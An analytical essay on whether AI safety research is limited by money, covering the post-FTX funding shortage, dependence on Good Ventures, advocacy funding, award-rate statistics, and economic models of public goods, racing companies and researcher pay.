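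Most of the AI grants came from "regrantors", more than 100 people outside the fund's staff who had their own budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and usually approved them within 72 hours. Beckstead and colleagues thought they wouldn't otherwise have heard of most of the projects the regrantors found. The fund's 119 grants under $50,000 totaled only about $2 million, and more than 20 of them paid for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety.

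After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced in *Some comments on recent FTX related events* that it was pausing most new grants for work on long-term risks, including AI. It invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, but warned that it expected to become stricter.

*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) explains Open Philanthropy's new funding bar. Staff ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-associated funders. They set the bar so that Open Philanthropy's capital could sustain the resulting yearly spending for decades. About 40 per cent of its own past spending clearly passed, and another 30 per cent would pass under certain conditions, such as a grant taking little time to investigate.

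Open Philanthropy stressed that the grants below its new funding bar hadn't been bad. It raised the bar because other funders had less money and there were more good projects to choose from, and it expected its own spending to stay level or rise. With a bigger budget it would have set the bar lower, so a lack of money limited the projects just below it.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and small projects, provides more direct evidence. According to its payout report by Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues (2023), applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. At the end of 2022 the fund raised its bar, which would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants it made earlier that year. By July 2023 it had about $1 million left, enough for one month, and had put on hold the bottom 40 per cent of the grants that passed the higher bar. Its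 grantmakers had already examined these projects and wanted to fund them, so a shortage of grantmakers or good proposals can't explain the delay.

### The shortage of 2023

That month, John Wentworth wrote in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* that grantmakers had told him for years that they had more money than good projects. Now he was hearing that Lightspeed Grants, a new funder, had far more promising applicants than it could support. He advised donors to give now and applicants to ask for less, and he thought grantmakers had much less reason to pay for recruiting and training newcomers.

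Wentworth wasn't a grantmaker and was relaying casual conversations, but several people who replied had the same impression. Someone at FAR.AI said it could definitely use more money, though it would still rather hire a good researcher than have that person earn money elsewhere and donate it. Another person blamed the shortage partly on FTX's low bar for funding, which had encouraged people to start projects that, in many cases, still needed funding after FTX's money was gone. If so, the collapse left more people competing for money than before FTX arrived.

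Others replied that Open Philanthropy's staff were still complaining of too few grantmakers. One commenter tried to reconcile the two accounts by comparing AI safety grants in 2022. Open Philanthropy made 53, averaging $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000. The commenter concluded that money was scarcer for individuals and small projects than for organisations. Someone else thought the real divide was between people grantmakers knew and people they didn't. The two explanations are hard to separate, because well-known people find it easier to raise the money to start an organisation.

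A few million dollars was enough to ease the Long-Term Future Fund's shortage. Linch (2023), one of its managers, wanted $6.2 million for the next six months but expected only $2.1 million. Another manager, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund a third to a half of a batch of AI safety applications he had assessed. Oliver Habryka, also a manager, thought the next $1.3 million would fund some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because many MATS participants needed money to continue their research. The managers made these statements in a fundraising appeal, but they had read the applications. By mid-September donors had given $1.1 million, which Open Philanthropy's matching raised to $3.3 million. Linch no longer thought the fund was very short of money, though it could still make good use of more.

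The effect of FTX's collapse on AI safety research is hard to isolate because share prices had also fallen, which reduced Open Philanthropy's capital, and interest in AI risk was growing quickly. Nobody measured how much useful research the field lost. But the episode shows that a field can have approved projects waiting for money even when its largest funder is short of grantmakers.

Wentworth's 2023 post is too old to show that established research groups are short of money today. Funding has grown severalfold since 2024, and in January 2026 FAR.AI had enough to plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

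### Depending on one donor

A group can still be short of money in a well-funded field if the main donor won't support it. In January 2025, Benjamin Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came through Open Philanthropy from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Many organisations received about 80 per cent of their budgets from the foundation.

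Good Ventures had by then decided to leave several areas of work that together made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grantmaking. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected groups for the unwelcome surprise. Todd's examples were many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can be sentient, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as LessWrong and MIRI. He added that many think tanks outside the United States were hard for Good Ventures to fund because they didn't want to appear influenced by an American donor.

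A cut that is small for the donor can remove most of a recipient's budget. If an organisation spends $2 million a year and gets 80 per cent of it from one foundation, losing that support leaves it with $400,000. Its other donors would have to give five times as much to replace the loss. Even an organisation with two funders may be less secure than it looks, since Moskovitz now also supplies part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money.

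Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Coefficient Giving wants to attract other donors, so it has some incentive to give a high figure. But an independent donor's money probably does do more good, because the donor can choose from everything that Good Ventures leaves out.

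### Political advocacy

Political advocacy is the largest kind of work that Good Ventures avoids or can't legally support. In the US, gifts to ordinary charities are tax-deductible, but these charities may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. Nonprofits known as 501(c)(4)s can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, but gifts to them aren't deductible. Private foundations such as Good Ventures can't fund election campaigns and face strict rules on anything close to lobbying.

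Coefficient Giving has more legal freedom than Good Ventures, but it worries about how political grants would affect its reputation. It makes some exceptions, such as the $3 million it gave in August 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress on AI.

In 2026 some people in effective altruism argued that donors should therefore move their money from research to advocacy. They pointed out that 11 large technology companies had spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. OpenAI accounted for a small share of AI companies' lobbying, but its spending had grown from $260,000 in 2023 to almost $3 million. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, spent $310,000. MATS, by comparison, had received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving.

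The contrast between $105 million and $310,000 is somewhat misleading, because technology companies also lobby about taxes, competition and privacy, and the Center for AI Safety isn't the only group that lobbies for safeguards. Anthropic, for instance, gave $20 million to another, Public First Action. The claim that Coefficient Giving made only three policy grants in 2025 was wrong. It came from searching a list of grants for the word "policy", and a reader quickly named five others, though most of these went to groups that do research or education under the rules for charities.

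A more serious problem is that a gap in spending doesn't show what another dollar would achieve. A safety group that spends $3 million instead of $310,000 might still lose to companies that can easily spend more. But politicians who have heard only from companies might be unusually open to a different view. Choosing between these possibilities requires evidence about how lobbying changes laws.

US tax rules give a more precise idea of how much better advocacy would have to be. Take a donor with an income of $5 million who plans to give $1 million to a research charity. Under the rules for 2026, the first 0.5 per cent of income given to charity, or $25,000, brings no deduction, and the rest saves at most 35 per cent:

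cost of the gift = $1,000,000 − 0.35 × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750

The donor could give $658,750 to a lobbying group at the same personal cost. The lobbying group is the better choice if it does at least 1.5 times as much good per dollar. State taxes or a gift of shares would change the figure. If lobbying is as neglected as its supporters believe, it could plausibly be more than 1.5 times as effective.

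A little evidence suggests that advocacy has people available but no money to employ them. One person with five or six years' lobbying experience and good contacts in the British government had found only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in up to a year of looking. But rejected researchers tell similar stories, even though research groups say they are short of people.

### Two organisations that lost their funding

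The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. It wanted the government to license the most advanced AI systems and require independent audits. It held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three congressional offices accepted changes it suggested for draft bills.

A former employee blamed the closure partly on funders who held advocacy to an unreasonably high standard. This person very roughly estimated that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the $800 million spent worldwide on AI safety each year, or 2.5 per cent. The true share could be between 1 and 15 per cent, because some funders keep political grants private.

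But the same account describes serious mistakes. The center hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding members left early. After talking to people who knew the funders, the former employee gave these failures more weight and admitted that nobody really knew how much the center had achieved.

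Funders also had a reason to be more careful with advocacy than with research, because a failed research project mostly wastes money, while clumsy lobbying can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or produce a bad law that is hard to repeal. So the closure doesn't show that funders neglect good advocacy. But if they had lacked only a competent group, they could have looked for people to found a better one, as Coefficient Giving now does in research. The former employee knew of no group that had taken over drafting strong federal legislation from the center.

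AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme for newcomers, had trouble raising money around the start of 2024. It matters here because it was designed to work without established mentors, with less experienced people proposing projects and leading small teams. The organisers argued that after MATS had chosen its mentors, dozens of others were still willing to help, and hundreds of applicants were worth helping.

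Marius Hobbhahn, who had attended both programmes, thought the camp was less useful than MATS but cost about a fiftieth as much. Even if it were only a tenth as useful, it would achieve five times as much per dollar, ignoring the value of participants' time. An Apollo Research employee doubted that they would have become a safety researcher without the camp, and reported that four of the six people on the company's interpretability team had attended it.

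Critics replied that the camp's participants were weaker on average and produced few papers, and that one of its two organisers had promoted poor research. Successful alumni are also the people most likely to defend a programme. Still, if Hobbhahn is even roughly right about the cost, a funder needs only modest confidence in the camp to support it. With more money, it could probably have trained more people without taking up scarce mentors' time.

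### What award rates can and can't show

Applicants often treat a low award rate as proof that funders are short of money. These figures show why it isn't:

| Funder | Applications | Awards | Share funded | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund open call, 2022 | 1,700 | 69 | 4% | $26 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023 | 911 | 196 | 22% | no figure |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 6% | $1 million |

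The Future Fund had more money than it knew how to spend, yet it funded only 4 per cent of applications. The Long-Term Future Fund funded 22 per cent in a year when it badly needed money. Both also supported causes other than AI, and they attracted different applicants, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that an award rate alone is almost no guide to whether money is scarce.

The Future Fund's scores are more informative. Its first reviewers gave at least 6 out of 10 to about 340 applications, and the fund supported about 60 of these (18 per cent). It can't have rejected the other 280 for lack of money, so either they looked worse on closer inspection or staff didn't have time to develop them. The fund had hoped to find technology founders new to its causes, but most of the good applications came from people already working on them. It estimated that its staff could do more than twice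 as much good per hour in other ways, and it had no plans for another call in the next couple of months.

The same uncertainty affects calls that fund only AI safety, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants in 2024, Open Philanthropy's $40 million call in 2025 and the UK government's £27 million Alignment Project. Suppose two funders each receive 500 applications and make 50 grants. The first finds 200 good proposals but has money for only 50. The second finds 50 good proposals, funds them all and has half its budget left. Both fund 10 per cent of applications, but another $10 million would support many more good projects at the first and none at the second.

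A third funder might make 50 grants because its staff had time to read only 100 applications. To tell these cases apart, funders would need to publish how many applications they examined properly, how many met their standards, how many of those they rejected only for lack of money, and how much money they had left. The data from the small grantmaking.ai round come close to this. Its reviewers endorsed nearly three times as many applications as it could fund, so by their standards it was short of money.

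Donors also need to know how good the rejected projects were. The Long-Term Future Fund has published lightly fictionalised descriptions of grants that it narrowly accepted or rejected, such as a six-month stipend for independent safety research. Readers can judge whether they would want to pay for similar projects. Funders could learn more by checking, a few years later, what became of the applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. If the two groups' projects had looked equally promising but only the funded group had produced useful research, the money for that group would have been well spent.

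### Research that is expensive to do at all

Some research, such as studies of how people behave when they use AI, can't start on a small budget, however good the idea. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. One had a complete proposal for a $300,000 neuroscience study of how people work with AI, but dropped it after losing a major grant. Another estimated that computational research cost less than $1,000 per paper.

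Much of the expense comes from the number of people needed. Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI system makes people better at a dangerous task, so they give it to one group and not to another. For a standard test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference,

people in each group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the usual spread of scores within a group. If recruiting, paying and supervising each person costs $150, the study becomes expensive very quickly as the difference gets smaller:

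| Difference to detect (d) | People needed in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 200 | $30,000 |
| 0.2 | 800 | $120,000 |
| 0.1 | 3,200 | $480,000 |

Halving the difference a study needs to detect quadruples its cost. A researcher with $30,000 can't run a $120,000 study at a quarter of the size, because it would probably miss the effect. Studies cost even more if the participants must be doctors or other specialists, and the results may be out of date once a company releases a new model.

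Researchers in the survey rated lack of time as a worse obstacle than lack of funding, though. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave time 2.6, funding 2.3 and difficulty finding participants 1.8. A larger grant can save researchers some time by paying for assistants, but it can't do much about slow ethics approval or supervisors who discourage research with people. Bo and colleagues also found that technical researchers were often unsure how to do such studies, so some would need a collaborator as well as money.

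The survey covers AI ethics as well as catastrophic risk, and about 70 per cent of the respondents worked at universities. Because they volunteered to answer questions about research with people, they may also have been unusually interested in it. The survey therefore can't show how many studies of catastrophic risk researchers have abandoned for lack of money. A funder could find out fairly cheaply by inviting proposals for studies that are ready to start, with staff and ethics approval in place, and need at least $100,000 for participants.

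## The public-goods argument for more spending, premise by premise

Projects that stop for lack of money are a reason to spend somewhat more on safety research. Some economists and AI researchers go much further and argue that the world should spend many times what it does now. They treat safety research as a public good, something that many people can use at once and from which nobody can easily be excluded. The argument has four premises:

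1. Knowledge of how to prevent an AI catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who didn't pay for it.
2. Companies and countries therefore produce too little of it.
3. More spending would produce more of it.
4. The extra knowledge would be worth more than it cost.

Shortages of mentors, grantmakers and ideas could weaken the last two premises, but not the first two. A reliable way to control AI systems would protect everyone, however few people could find it, and a company would still have too little reason to pay for it. But if nobody is available to direct the work, another dollar may buy very little research, and if the problem is intractable, more research may not make anyone much safer.

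### Adding up everyone's benefit

Economists judge how much of a public good to produce using a rule that Paul Samuelson set out in 1954. A sandwich benefits only its buyer, so it is worth making if the buyer values it at more than its cost. A published safety study can help everyone at once, so under Samuelson's rule production should continue until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost.

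Suppose that a safety study costs $10 million and that there are three AI companies. Each further study is worth less than the one before:

| Study | Worth to each company | Worth to everyone else | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $12 million | $40 million | $76 million |
| Second | $8 million | $30 million | $54 million |
| Third | $5 million | $20 million | $35 million |
| Fourth | $3 million | $12 million | $21 million |
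| Fifth | $2 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| Sixth | $1 million | $3 million | $6 million |

A company acting alone would pay for the first study but not the second, and it might not pay for the first if it expected a rival to do so. If the three companies pooled their money, they would buy three studies, because the third is worth $15 million to them together. The world as a whole should buy five studies but not a sixth, which would cost more than it is worth to everyone combined, so the world can spend too much even on a public good.

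Suppose that experienced researchers are so scarce that a study costs $30 million. The right number of studies falls from five to three, and no company acting alone would pay for any. If a study costs $80 million, the right number is zero. The studies are public goods at every price, and each would help as many people as before, but whether anyone should buy more of them depends on the price.

### What companies can keep for themselves

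AI companies do pay for some safety research, and they have commercial reasons to. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that safety is often hard to separate from product quality. Customers avoid chatbots that invent facts, so a company that solved this problem would win business from its rivals. Companies have also put much work into training models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models better behaved and more useful.

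Companies win few customers by preventing a rare catastrophe. Trout argues that they neglect this work, especially exploratory research, which costs a lot before anyone knows whether it will succeed and produces ideas that competitors can copy. Startups that must raise revenue quickly have even less reason to pay for it.

A company could keep a safety method secret, but then the method would protect people only from that company's models. If the company publishes it, rivals get it free. Either way, the company can't charge people for the catastrophe it helps them avoid, so it captures only a small part of what the research is worth.

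Trout's evidence that companies do too little includes reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to close its team for aligning superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. When the question gave biased AI decisions as an example of safety research, about as many wanted more, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. The evidence is consistent with underprovision, but a company might also close a research team because it thought the team was making no progress. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI products, although the company didn't pay for the study.

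The insurance proposal is meant to let one party collect more of the benefit of safety research. If every leading developer had to insure against catastrophe with the same insurer, that insurer would save money whenever research made any of them safer, so it would have a reason to fund the research. This would be like the three companies in the example above pooling their money. But Trout doesn't expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI, because those wouldn't make existing customers safer.

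Companies may underinvest in preventing even everyday harms. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that rents a language model to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, and competition leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The developer may spend too little because the fees it negotiates don't fully reflect how much its safety spending benefits its customers. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The developer should have even less incentive to prevent these, since most of the people harmed would have no contract with it.

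### Racing companies and countries

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have little reason to prevent harms that fall on other people or are hard to trace, and those that spend heavily on safety may fall behind competitors that don't. The report adds that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, so countries can face the same competitive pressure.

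Both pressures appear in a second model by Gan, the economist whose work on computing power came up earlier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the same 18-month scenario to three racing AI companies, again with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that was best for the three of them, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent.

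The companies go too fast partly because each counts only a third of the danger it creates, which is the public-goods problem, and partly because they are in a contest for a commercial prize. In Gan's model, removing the contest first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69 per cent if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the public-goods problem is removed first. Its average share over the two orders is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent with the 25 per cent starting chance. Paying for all the companies' safety research would leave the contest in place.

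Agreements to share the burden have been weak so far. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan thinks the audits could reduce risk by making companies work harder on safety, but each company would gain as much as before from going faster.

### How much Bengio and Jones would spend

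In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, comparable to what they spend on making AI more capable. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

They didn't calculate what a third would achieve, and they were cautious about whether money would be enough. Some problems might need breakthroughs, so they did not know whether technical work could solve those problems in time. They argued that more research might still help because people had done so little. They also wrote that government bodies overseeing AI would need far more talent as well as funding.

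Besides ordinary grants, Bengio and colleagues suggested prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it. These help when it's unclear whether funding will produce results, because the government pays only for success. They also take little of a grantmaker's time at the start. But someone must be able to recognise success, which is much easier when the goal is to fix a measurable fault in today's models than when it is to align AI systems that don't exist yet. Researchers also need money to live on before they win.

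In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much spending is worthwhile. He treats the United States as one person who can consume less for ten years to reduce a risk of extinction at the end of that decade. He starts with a risk of 1 per cent and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Adjusted for the ten-year delay, this value implies that people would pay about 61 per cent of one year's income to remove the avoidable half of the risk.

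The answer then depends on how well spending works. Jones describes this by the share of the avoidable risk that an entire year's GDP would remove. In his model,

value of the first dollar = 0.61 × 10 × −ln(1 − q)

where q is that share and 10 is the number of years. If the result is below one dollar, the best amount to spend is zero. The three middle rows of this table use Jones's results for the best level of spending, and the first and last come from solving his equation for other values of q:

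| Avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Value of the first dollar | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $0.99 | 0% |
| 20% | $1.36 | 7.2% |
| 50% (Jones's baseline) | $4.23 | 15.8% |
| 80% | $9.82 | 12.5% |
| 99% | $28.09 | 6.9% |

The best level of spending is highest when spending is moderately effective, because very effective spending removes most of the avoidable risk cheaply. Below a certain effectiveness, the best level drops abruptly to zero. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20 per cent of the avoidable risk, the country should spend 7.2 per cent of GDP every year, or more than $2 trillion, but if it would remove only 15 per cent, the country should spend nothing. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell these two cases apart.

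The best level of spending also depends on Jones's other assumptions. Doubling the initial risk to 2 per cent raises the level from 15.8 to 23.2 per cent of GDP, and halving the initial risk lowers it to 8.3 per cent. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the level would be 5.9 per cent. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the level from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

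To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in about a third.

These proportions depend on the ranges Jones drew from. He treated every value of q between 0 and 99 per cent as equally likely, and did the same for the share of the risk that spending could remove. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about alignment research would put most of the weight near zero, and would get an optimal spending level of zero far more often. Jones's calculation shows that a small risk to everyone's life can justify enormous spending if the spending works, but he has to assume that it works.

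The model also weakens the idea that countries do too little mainly because they expect others to pay. Jones gives no weight to foreigners or, in his baseline, to future generations. If he is right, the US government should be spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year just to protect Americans alive today. Since it doesn't, either it has misjudged the country's interests or it doesn't believe the spending would work. Expecting others to pay is a better explanation for small countries, whose citizens would receive only a tiny part of the benefit.

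### Underprovided does not mean underfunded

Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggests a minimum of 1 per cent of US GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post that presents his paper to effective altruists, claims that funding is more than three orders of magnitude too low, or less than a thousandth of what it should be.

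But Jones asks how much a country should give up to reduce the risk, not how much it should give to researchers. He compares this to COVID-19, when the US lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly because people went out less and worked less. Similarly, a country could reduce the risk from AI by accepting slower AI development, and the lost income would count towards Jones's 1 per cent.

The research field could not absorb $310 billion. That is $500 million for each of the roughly 620 people at technical safety organisations. The total is about 170 times what the big funders outside AI companies expected to give in 2026. If it all went on salaries and the supply elasticity of researchers were 0.5, the number of researchers would rise 5.5-fold and their pay 30-fold. The formula is unreliable over such a large range, but it illustrates how little of the money might turn into research. Chips and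 AI agents could absorb more, provided someone could direct and check the work.

Safety research is underprovided if there is a worthwhile way to get more of it. It is underfunded only if giving researchers more money is one such way. In the earlier example of a field with 100 mentors and $120 million, $15 million went unspent. Another mentor could have made room for five more juniors, so research was underprovided, but an extra donation would have achieved nothing. Similarly, an outside group may need access to an AI company's unreleased model, which the company could easily grant but a donor can't buy.

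*Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* takes this to the extreme. It models two AI companies that continually choose how fast to develop their technology. Safety, which includes both alignment research and society's preparedness, improves at a fixed rate that money can't increase. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. When the companies are level with each other, both will pause if they aren't too far ahead of safety, but beyond a certain point both will race. Safety is still a public good in this model, but the only way to get more of it in time is to slow AI development.

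Between these extremes, money helps but may help less than restraint. Gan tested a rule that made every company use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent. That is more than the third of research computing that Bengio and colleagues asked for, which would be about 18 per cent of a company's computing power in Gan's scenario. Because returns diminish, the fivefold increase makes safety knowledge grow only 62 per cent faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 per cent with safety's share still at 5 per cent. If the companies couldn't agree to slow down, the cut of 21 percentage points from more safety computing would still be worth a great deal.

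Slowing AI development would be expensive, but perhaps less so than people imagine. The economist Wolfers (2026) argues in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* that Americans should get more comfortable with losing their economic bet on AI, because the investment so far amounts to only a year or two of growth. This comparison leaves out the benefits of AI that slower development would delay, such as new medicines.

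### What higher pay costs donors and the public

Where money can attract more researchers, it may do so at a price that looks absurd to a donor but is reasonable for society. Suppose that 600 researchers earn $200,000 each and that the supply elasticity is 0.5. To attract one more person, the field must raise pay by a third of 1 per cent, or $667. If everyone gets the same raise, it costs $400,000 for the 600 people already there. With the newcomer's salary, funders pay about $600,000, three times the wage. In general,

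funders' cost of one more researcher = pay × (1 + 1/e)

where e is the supply elasticity. This is the cost of a single hire. The average cost is higher after a big expansion, because pay keeps rising along the way.

Only $200,000 of the $600,000 is a cost to society. That is roughly what the newcomer's work was worth in the job they gave up. The other $400,000 is a transfer from funders to researchers who would have done the same work without it, so society as a whole doesn't lose it.

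If the newcomer's research is worth $450,000 to the world, a donor who cares only about the research and paid $600,000 for it has overpaid by $150,000. But the public as a whole has gained $250,000, because the newcomer gave up only $200,000 of other work to do the research. The donor is still right to consider the $400,000 difference between the payment and the value of that other work, since it could have paid for something else, such as computing power or lobbying. When people disagree about whether AI safety "needs more money", one side often means the return to donors and the other means the gain to the public.

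For a government, the transfer isn't quite free. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, credits Arthur Pigou with the point that taxes usually cost the economy more than they raise, because people work, save or invest less to avoid them. Samuelson's condition in its simple form holds only if taxes have no such effect. Suppose that each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents. Hiring the newcomer then has these costs:

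| Supply elasticity | Funders pay | Part that goes on raises for existing researchers | Cost to society if donors pay | Cost to society if taxpayers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $380,000 |
| 1 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $320,000 |
| 3 | $267,000 | $67,000 | $200,000 | $280,000 |

Research worth $450,000 passes the test in every row, though at an elasticity of 0.5 the tax-funded hire passes only narrowly.

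Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that AI companies use, and spending the revenue on safety research. This could do less economic harm than an income tax, which discourages useful work. A GPU tax would discourage AI development, which is partly what someone worried about an AI race wants. But it would also make safety experiments more expensive unless the government exempted them, and it is difficult to tell safety research from other AI research.

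In Jones's baseline, safety spending would still be worthwhile if pay rose. If safety work cost three times as much as he assumed, the first dollar would buy $1.41 of benefit, and the best level of spending would fall from 15.8 to about 8 per cent of GDP. This calculation treats the whole increase as a real cost, though much of it would be a transfer. In his case where spending a year's GDP removes only 20 per cent of the avoidable risk, the first dollar buys $1.36 of benefit at his assumed cost, so a threefold real increase in cost would make the best level of spending zero.

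What society gives up also depends on where the new hire worked before. If a safety laboratory hires from another safety laboratory, the field pays more for the same research. If the hire leaves a team that was making AI more capable, the public may benefit from the loss of their old work, if that work was adding to the danger. If no suitable person will come at any salary, the whole budget increase is a transfer, so society loses little but gains no research.

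### Training and vetting as public goods

The shortages themselves may result from underspending. Mentors come from training, which is partly a public good, so employers can be expected to provide too little of that as well. Someone who says that money can't help because there are too few mentors is treating the number of mentors as fixed.

Economists outside AI are familiar with the general argument. *From Automation to Augmentation (2026)* proves that companies invest too little in designing work around people, partly because workers take the skills they gain to other employers. The same reasoning applies to training. However, the proof rests on a model's assumptions and doesn't show how large the problem is in any particular field.

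An AI safety laboratory might have to spend $200,000 in salary and supervision to train a graduate, who would then do an extra $400,000 worth of research. If there is a 60 per cent chance that another safety group will hire the graduate before they do that research, the laboratory can expect only $160,000 of benefit, so it doesn't train anyone. The field loses $200,000 in net benefit each time. A donor could make the training worthwhile for the laboratory by giving it a little over $40,000 per graduate. That would be an excellent return, so in this case the field could use more money, contrary to what some claim.

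Trainees can cover some of the cost by accepting low pay while they learn, and many fellows do. But few graduates can pay for years of a senior researcher's attention, and most of the benefit would go to the public anyway.

Grantmakers' investigations could benefit many funders in the same way. If five funders would each spend 40 hours investigating the same project, sharing one investigation would free 160 hours for other projects. But each funder may also wait for another to go first. In 2019, three funders deferred to a fourth on one applicant, and the fourth didn't have time. Grantmakers may also be less frank when others will read their notes, and if all funders rely on the same investigation, one mistake can lead them all to reject a good project.

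Published research agendas are closer to a pure public good. An experienced researcher who spends three months writing up open problems may save hundreds of newcomers from choosing a useless project, but other people will write the resulting papers and get most of the credit. Anyone can read Levine's list of problems for mathematicians for free, including people no mentor has time to meet. Such lists are a cheap way to spread research taste, although a list can only convey what its author can put into words.

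If training is so valuable, earlier spending on it should have made a big difference by now. In the earlier example of mentor growth, a field that starts with 100 mentors, each training four juniors every three years, has 361 mentors after six years. A field with only enough money for each mentor to train two has 196. Someone who examined the second field at that point would find too few mentors and more money than it could spend, and might wrongly conclude that funding had never been the problem.

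The history of AI safety fits this story only in part. In 2021 donors had the money to pay for more of the training programmes that Steiner was calling for, but they spent too little of it. Todd estimated that they were giving away about 1 per cent of their committed funds each year. In 2023 money was short, and the Long-Term Future Fund struggled to support people who had just finished MATS. Some of those people might have been mentors by 2026, but nobody has counted how many left the field, so the size of the effect is unknown.

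More money in earlier years would also have had a limited effect, because there were few mentors in 2021 and they could train only so many people. Another short course for beginners would do little, because the field already produces more fellows than it has jobs for. Funding would have to go instead to later stages of training, such as two or three years of supervised work, or to freeing existing mentors from administration.

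The main weakness of the case for training is how long training takes. If it takes three years to turn a junior researcher into a mentor, money spent at the end of 2026 produces its first mentors at the end of 2029, and those mentors' trainees will take even longer. The racing companies Gan describes go from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months. If anything like that begins soon, most of the benefit of new training will come too late. Research agendas and shared investigations can help within months, so this problem affects them much less.

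Training also doesn't reliably produce rare insight. If only a few hundred people in the world could make the necessary discovery, a programme might teach thousands of others to run good experiments without making the discovery much more likely. It could still help by finding some of those few hundred and giving them a reason to join the field.

Finally, if alignment is intractable in the time available, better-trained researchers will fail too. Companies and countries would still be providing too little of a public good, but that good would be restraint, and the way to get more of it would be an agreement to slow down. The agreement would require some money for negotiators and for research on how to verify compliance.

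## Whether to spend now or wait

Money can turn junior researchers into mentors, but this takes several years, so what limits the field depends partly on how much time it has. Donors who expect a lot of new money to arrive soon therefore have to decide what to pay for before it comes.

In the earlier example of mentor growth, a field with 100 mentors has 190 after three years if each trains four juniors, but 140 if it can afford only two juniors per mentor. A mentor on $300,000 with four juniors on $150,000 each costs $900,000 a year, so the field could then use $171 million a year with 190 mentors, but only $126 million with 140. Hiring the extra 200 juniors costs $90 million over the three years. A donor who waited until the end of that period to give the $90 million would be too late to have the extra 50 mentors trained by then. But if AI outperforms the best researchers before the three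 years are up, the $90 million will have bought only the juniors' own work.

### The money expected from Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its first public sale of shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes where charitable money could come from:

| Source | Worth at $83 a share | When it could be given |
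|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company | $70 billion | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares, with Anthropic's match | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |

The employee figure is adjusted from a TechCrunch estimate based on a price of $95 a share. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching scheme. Anthropic adds three shares for each share given by longer-serving employees and one for each share given by newer employees.

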